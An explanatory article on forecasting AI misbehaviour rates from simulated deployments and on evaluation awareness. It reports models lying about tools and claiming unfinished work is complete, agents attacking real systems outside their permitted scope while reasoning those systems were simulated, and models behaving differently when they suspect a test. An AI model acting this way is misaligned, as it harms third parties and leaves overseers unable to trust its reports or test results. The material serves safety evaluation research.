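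In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15. But much of the correlation may arise because some behaviours are consistently more common than others. GPT-5.4, for example, presented made-up facts as true in 322 of every 100,000 replies and gave unsafe help with self-harm in fewer than four. Anyone who knew the previous model's rates could have predicted that difference without a simulation.

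The researchers therefore also compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with the assumption that each rate would be the same as for GPT-5.2. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 behaviours.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Previous model's rate | Actual rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
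| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 281.2 | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Overall, the simulation did not predict rates better than the previous model's rates did (p = 0.66). It was more accurate on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but large errors on the others cancelled that advantage. The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. The simulation predicted a rate well below the previous model's, but the actual rate was more than three times the previous model's.

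The method was more useful when behaviour changed. The simulation gave the closer estimate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A developer can't know beforehand which behaviours will change, but relying on last year's rate is dangerous for those that do.

The simulation also predicted the direction of large changes well. For nine kinds of forbidden content, OpenAI had another test, which used difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The rates for these nine kinds changed 27 times between successive models, 13 times by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 large changes correctly, and the difficult prompts predicted 7, about as many as guessing would. Across all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts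 16. Many safety benchmarks resemble the difficult prompts because their designers choose situations that are likely to cause trouble.

The forecasts and the outcomes both depend on the same judge. If the judge misses half the lies in each, the forecast can match the measured rate perfectly even though both rates are half the true one. The results therefore show how well the simulation predicts the rate the judge will measure, not how often the behaviour occurs.

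### Two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real system, or because users bring different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Let $r_{\text{old}}$ be the forecast from the previous model's conversations, $r_{\text{new}}$ the rate from replaying the new model's own conversations, and $r_{\text{real}}$ the actual rate. Then

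$$\frac{r_{\text{real}}}{r_{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\frac{r_{\text{real}}}{r_{\text{new}}}}_{\text{environment}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{inputs}}.$$

Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the replay of the new conversations gives 15, and the actual rate is 30. Changed inputs account for a factor of 1.5 and the environment for a factor of 2, so the actual rate is three times the forecast. If the actual rate were 10, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would look perfect.

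Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real system. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, a problem they have since addressed. They see it as good news that the environment caused most of these errors, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do.

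There is less reason to trust rates from wholly synthetic benchmarks. OpenAI had real conversations, its own models and full knowledge of its own systems, and its estimate for the rate of one tool-related behaviour was still off by a factor of 21. Someone who invents the tools, data and requests can get the environment wrong in many more ways, and can't calculate this split without records from deployment.

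Changed inputs may also matter more for other models than for the GPT-5 models, which were successive versions of one product. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the forecasts would hold after a sudden change in what a model can do. Rates also varied from week to week while the model stayed the same, so a single "deployment rate" is an average over changing conditions. For a typical behaviour, this weekly variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of it.

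### Simulating tools and users

The ChatGPT forecasts regenerate one reply at a time, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each can depend on files that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems would also risk the damage the forecast is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools in about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using coding agents.

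The simulator had access to the original record, a database of past tool replies and read-only network services. It also had a copy of the code from the time of the conversation, in which it could actually run some commands. To test realism, another language model was shown a real run and a simulated one and had to identify the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean the model could not tell the two apart. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real runs.

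This partly solves the problem that language models are poor at working out what a tool call changes. But the original record helps less once the new model departs from it, as any agent that finds a new way to do damage must. Williams and colleagues also note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so a simulator that leaves out these failures may give rates that are too low. They published forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent but did not compare them with what it did after release. The evidence for agents therefore shows that a simulation can reproduce known rates, which is easier than predicting new ones.

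Simulated users introduce another error. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of customer, using the same agent and the same 165 airline and shop tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated customers were more polite, gave more details at the start and complained less when the agent made a mistake.

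These figures measure task success, but the same difference could hide unsafe actions. If a simulated customer gives the order number at once, the test can't show whether the agent would have guessed which order to cancel. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't correct for the difference. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a study by Seshadri and colleagues in which simulated users made an agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Changing only the model that played the user changed the success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

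Outside researchers usually have no access to a company's conversations. Williams and colleagues tested their method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data, and individual errors could be much larger. In a separate post, OpenAI reported that 95% of its WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the actual rate. Estimates this accurate can distinguish a common problem from a very rare one, but they can't show whether a small change to an agent has made it safer.

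### Behaviour that a replay will miss

Replaying ordinary conversations is unlikely to produce very rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

An audit needs more than one example to discover an unknown kind of failure. Williams and colleagues assumed that theirs would reliably find any new type that appeared at least ten times in the sample. Because counts vary by chance, a type would need an expected count of about 20 for them to be confident of seeing at least ten cases. In a sample of about 700,000 conversations, that is a rate of roughly one in 35,000. The audit could miss rarer types, and it could also miss more common ones if ten examples are not always enough.

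Researchers can test dangerous situations more often than they occur in deployment and correct for their overrepresentation afterwards, but only if they know which situations are dangerous. Suppose the incident agent has just been given a new delete tool. No old conversation includes the tool, so replaying more of them would not help. A major strength of synthetic tests is that they can give the agent the tool a thousand times. The result is the agent's unsafe rate when the danger is present, which is only one part of a forecast of its unsafe rate in deployment.

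### From a benchmark to expected incidents

The number of incidents a builder should expect is

$$E = N \times h \times u \times m.$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $h$ is the chance that a task contains the hazard, $u$ is the unsafe rate when the hazard is present, and $m$ is the chance that nothing catches the unsafe action before it does harm. For the incident agent, the hazard is a false report of success about a disk that is still in use. The values below are invented.

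| Factor | Value | Where it could come from |
|---|---:|---|
| Tasks, $N$ | 1,000,000 | Usage records or plans |
| Chance of the hazard, $h$ | 0.001 | Logs of the real tools, checked against the true state |
| Unsafe rate given the hazard, $u$ | 0.2 | A synthetic benchmark with realistic hazards |
| Chance of not being caught, $m$ | 0.1 | Tests of the real safeguards, and reviews of past incidents |

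A million tasks would contain 1,000 hazards. The agent would act unsafely in 200 of these, and safeguards would miss 20 of the unsafe actions:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 20.$$

A synthetic benchmark can supply $u$ but not $h$, because its designers decide how often the hazard appears. MCP-Injector's fault mix comes from bug reports, so it can't supply $h$ either. A benchmark can estimate $m$ only if it includes the same safeguards and human oversight as the deployment. A reader who mistook the 20% for the unsafe rate across all tasks would forecast 20,000 incidents instead of 20.

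Running more test episodes will not improve a poor estimate of the other factors. With 100 deletions in 500 episodes, the 95% Wilson interval for $u$ runs from about 17% to 24%, which corresponds to a forecast of 17 to 24 incidents. If the builder knows $h$ only to within a factor of ten, the forecast ranges from 2 to 200. Examining tool logs is therefore probably a better use of the builder's time than running the benchmark again.

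The factors also have to describe the same hazards. Suppose half of the 1,000 hazards are easy to notice and half are hard. The agent acts unsafely in 10% of the easy cases, and safeguards miss 2% of those actions, which gives one incident. In the hard cases, the agent acts unsafely 30% of the time and safeguards miss 18% of those actions, which gives 27. The total is 28, but multiplying the simple averages, 20% for the agent and 10% for the safeguards, gives only 20. This estimate is too low because the safeguards miss a larger share of unsafe actions in the cases where the agent acts unsafely more often. Multiplying the rates separately for each kind of hazard and adding the results corrects the error.

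A new model can change several factors at once. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when it acts as an agent. But in Astra's system card, OpenAI also reports that the model's monitorability, meaning how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour, has decreased, and that the company now monitors all of Astra's external use of tools for misalignment. If a new model lowered $u$ from 0.2 to 0.1 while $m$ rose from 0.1 to 0.3, expected incidents would rise from 20 to 30, even though the benchmark showed a much safer agent.

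The result is an average, and the actual count could vary widely. If one cloud service started sending false confirmations, thousands of agents might receive them within an hour. A builder could then see no incidents for months and 50 in one afternoon. The calculation also gives every incident equal weight, so permanent deletions and needless restarts need separate forecasts.

Comparing two designs requires less information. If both do the same tasks with the same tools and the same safeguards, $N$, $h$ and $m$ cancel:

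$$\frac{E_A}{E_B} = \frac{u_A}{u_B}.$$

An agent with an unsafe rate of 10% would cause half as many incidents as one with a rate of 20%, whether the hazard appears in one task in a thousand or one in a million. This holds only if both agents meet the hazard equally often and safeguards catch the same share of their unsafe actions. These conditions may fail because an agent that checks a disk more often may receive more false readings, and one that explains its plans clearly may be easier to stop.

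## Do agents act differently when they can tell they are being tested?

A synthetic environment can copy every tool the incident agent will use and still differ from the real job, because the agent may recognise the environment as artificial. Evaluation awareness is a model's judgement, right or wrong, that it is being tested. If an agent suspects a test more often in the laboratory than at work, that difference is itself a shift between test and deployment.

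This change in behavior can make the measured rate of unsafe actions too low or too high. If the incident agent suspects that someone is checking whether it verifies volumes before deleting them, it may verify more carefully than it would on an ordinary night, which lowers the rate. If it concludes that the volumes are imitations, it may skip the check because deleting them would harm nobody, which raises the rate.

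Suppose an agent suspects a test in a share $a_T$ of test episodes and $a_D$ of deployment episodes, and acts unsafely at rate $r_S$ when it suspects a test and $r_N$ when it doesn't. If nothing else differs between the two settings, the error in the test rate is

$$R_T - R_D = (a_T - a_D)(r_S - r_N).$$

Suppose an agent suspects it is being tested in 80% of test episodes and 5% of deployment episodes. If it acts unsafely in 2% of episodes when suspicious and 10% otherwise, its overall unsafe rate is 3.6% in the test and 9.6% in deployment. Swapping the 2% and the 10% gives 8.4% in the test and 2.4% in deployment. The two rates are equal if the agent is equally suspicious in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't change how often it acts unsafely. Most published figures on evaluation awareness concern only the first condition.

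### Measuring suspicion

Williams and colleagues, who forecast misbehaviour rates from simulated ChatGPT conversations, also measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model the full record of a conversation and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They had a monitor search the original model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about the oversight process. The table gives the percentage of records that each method flagged.

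| Source of the records | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real conversations | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100.00 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100.00 | 0.000 | 29.06 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93 | 0.000 | 1.46 |

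GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. It labelled simulated conversations as tests about as often, and it recognised nearly every traditional test. The simulated conversations were harder to tell from real ones because everything before the last reply came from a real conversation. The real conversations labelled as tests were mostly false alarms, many of them from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

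Asking a model whether it is being tested shows whether it can recognise a test when asked, but it may not have considered the question during the task. GPT-5.2 relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The answer can also depend on how the question is asked. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 partway through a task whether its actions might do real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers. That rose to 27% when the question was described as a private note that its operators would not read.

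Reading the reasoning avoids prompting the model, but it misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. It also counts passing mentions of being tested, even though the model may then carry on as if the situation were real. The methods can give very different results. In the tests for cheating, GPT-5.2's measured awareness was 100%, 76% or 1.2%, depending on the method, so a researcher would have little basis for choosing a value of $a_T$ for the formula.

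Comparison with real traffic gives either method a baseline, such as a model labelling 5% of ordinary conversations as tests. But it requires deployment records, and it shows only whether suspicion is similar in tests and real use, not whether suspicion affects behaviour.

### A simulated coding deployment

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tried to remove the difference in suspicion for an agent with tools. They simulated a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working as a research assistant inside the company. Another model played the human colleagues and wrote the tool replies. The team started from Petri, an open-source program for auditing models, but it often produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake replies. So they copied the tools from the real Claude Code, along with the way it handles the agent's history.

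To check how realistic the simulation was, they took records of staff at their own institute using Claude Code, had a model summarise each record as a task, and ran those tasks in the simulation. They then showed Claude models a real record beside a simulated one and asked which was more likely to be a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Because the simulated tasks came from the real records, the models couldn't identify the simulation by differences in the tasks.

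In the scenarios the team wanted to study, the agent had a chance to sabotage safety research. The models could still identify these as tests, often citing the high stakes. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness. A better simulator can't reduce it, but can reduce environment-driven awareness, which comes from odd tool replies or implausible users.

But task-driven awareness doesn't always cause error. If agents receive the same alarming tasks in deployment, they should suspect a test about as often there, which makes $a_T$ and $a_D$ about equal. The incident agent, for example, might find a naturally occurring false report of success just as odd as an injected one. Task-driven awareness causes error when a test is full of situations that are rare in deployment, as a stress set is.

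Injected faults can also reveal to an agent that it is being tested. OpenAI says that stronger models more easily notice inconsistent tool replies, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). An hour-old log that conflicts with every other tool's timestamps is one such clue. A researcher who compares faulty and fault-free runs should therefore also compare how often the agent voices suspicion in each. OpenAI adds that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so the 62% is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

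Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. They recorded no such mentions by GPT-5, but they couldn't read its reasoning. The model running the simulation could rewind a conversation after the agent became suspicious and try again, so a count based only on the final version would miss some of the suspicion. Souly and colleagues report the final version, all versions and an average separately. In later tests, UK AISI again saw no spontaneous sabotage, this time from Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but could not rule out that awareness of the test was the reason.

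### Guessing what the test is for

Agents looked less safe when they suspected a test more often, according to a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that Infobae describes. The study compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Every model respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in their reasoning in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases and 4.6–23.5% of the real ones.

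A model's guess about what the test measured seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models that correctly guessed they were supposed to respect warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions planted in the data succeeded 22.8% of the time. This may be because a warning that arrives through a tool can look like a planted instruction, which a model trying to resist such instructions would ignore.

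The comparison doesn't prove that the guess caused the failure. Nobody assigned the guesses at random, and the warnings that looked most like planted instructions may have been the easiest to ignore for other reasons. The test cases also only approximately matched the real ones. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model will act more safely when it suspects a test, since it may be wrong about what is being tested.

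### Agents that called the real internet a simulation

In 2026, several agents made the reverse mistake, acting on real systems during cybersecurity tests while their reasoning described those systems as simulated. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic first said the models acted because they believed their targets were part of the exercise. It later concluded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs, and that their reasoning was biased towards calling the internet a simulation.

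The evidence for bias is strongest for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool reply from the model's run, without the rest of the history, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the replies to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5's reasoning during the run had clearly treated about 1% of them that way. Some gap is reasonable, because the model in the run had been told that it was in a simulation and the copies had not. But the model also interpreted signs of a real system as proof of how elaborate the simulation was, so hardly anything could have counted as evidence that it was not in a simulation.

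Anthropic then tested whether the stated belief controlled the behaviour. It replayed the run from just before a harmful decision, with simulated tool replies, and added evidence that the system was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45%, the same share as before. It stopped taking the original route only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

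An unreleased Anthropic model, by contrast, backed off in every replay when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real. It backed off in 14% of replays after a neutral opening, and in none when the statement called the environment a simulation. Believing that nothing was real does seem to have made this model more willing to continue, although inserting text into a model's reasoning is a cruder intervention than changing what it believes. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the task.

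### The UK institute's replay

The 19 out-of-scope actions described earlier came from an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. Unlike in Anthropic's incidents, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the most serious were aimed at a real software project and its maintainer. The institute said in its *Incident Report* that it could not be certain how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

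UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces a replay to examine that question. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task from a summary of the agent's earlier work and simulated every tool reply. They inserted up to 16 statements into the summary, implying or stating outright that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the agent continue, and in separate copies of the situation they asked it about the target.

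After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, which rules out a true rate below about 89%. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. The instruction reduced attacks much more than the added facts did, although the facts alone should have been enough to stop them.

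This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement of fact stopped the same model. Placement may explain part of the difference, because Anthropic put the statement immediately before the next action, whereas the institute put its additions in a summary of earlier work. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came last, but in only 40% when three of the model's turns followed it.

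Järviniemi and colleagues describe the model's thinking as motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial world, although that date was correct. The researchers suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to the training data and call their evidence indirect.

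Six of the seven models in the researchers' main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models. The replay was also a simulation, so a model that suspected this was right. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the analysis for this reason.

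### Reading a rate from a suspicious model

Another test by Järviniemi and colleagues may be biased in both directions. They placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often each pursued an out-of-scope attack as far as attempting its last step. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Three newer Claude models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in at most 1%.

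GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may be higher than it would be in a real exercise. The newer Claude models said they suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in 2% of runs. Their low rates of unsafe action may therefore reflect better alignment, better detection of tests, or both, and the researchers say they can't tell which.

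A clean result can be much weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. Opus 5.5 attempted the last step in none of its 300 runs. If the runs were independent, its rate is below about 1% by the rule of three. But if it had suspected a test in 270 of them, only the other 30 would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and they could rule out only rates above about 10%. Even those 30 would be doubtful evidence, because the model might have suspected a test without writing it down.

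Recognising a test doesn't by itself show that a model changed its behaviour. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of runs, yet it still had the highest attack rate. Comparing runs where a model suspected a test with runs where it didn't also fails to show whether suspicion changed its behaviour, because the most dangerous situations may also be the most obviously artificial.

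A high rate of unsafe actions from a model that calls its environment simulated is harder to dismiss. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, because agents have also called their environment simulated while acting on real systems. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. This is good evidence that the failure can happen outside a test, but weaker evidence of how often it does, since a model that doubts that its environment is real in 89% of test runs and under 1% of real ones could behave quite differently in the two.

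To measure the effect of suspicion directly, a researcher has to vary the clues that an episode is a test while keeping the danger the same. The incident agent could receive the same false report of success in two sets of episodes, one with realistic company data and one with obvious placeholders such as "test_user_1". If it voices more suspicion in the second set but deletes in-use disks just as often, suspicion probably has little effect on that decision. If the deletion rates differ, the realistic set better predicts behavior in deployment, provided its clues are no stronger than those the agent would encounter there.
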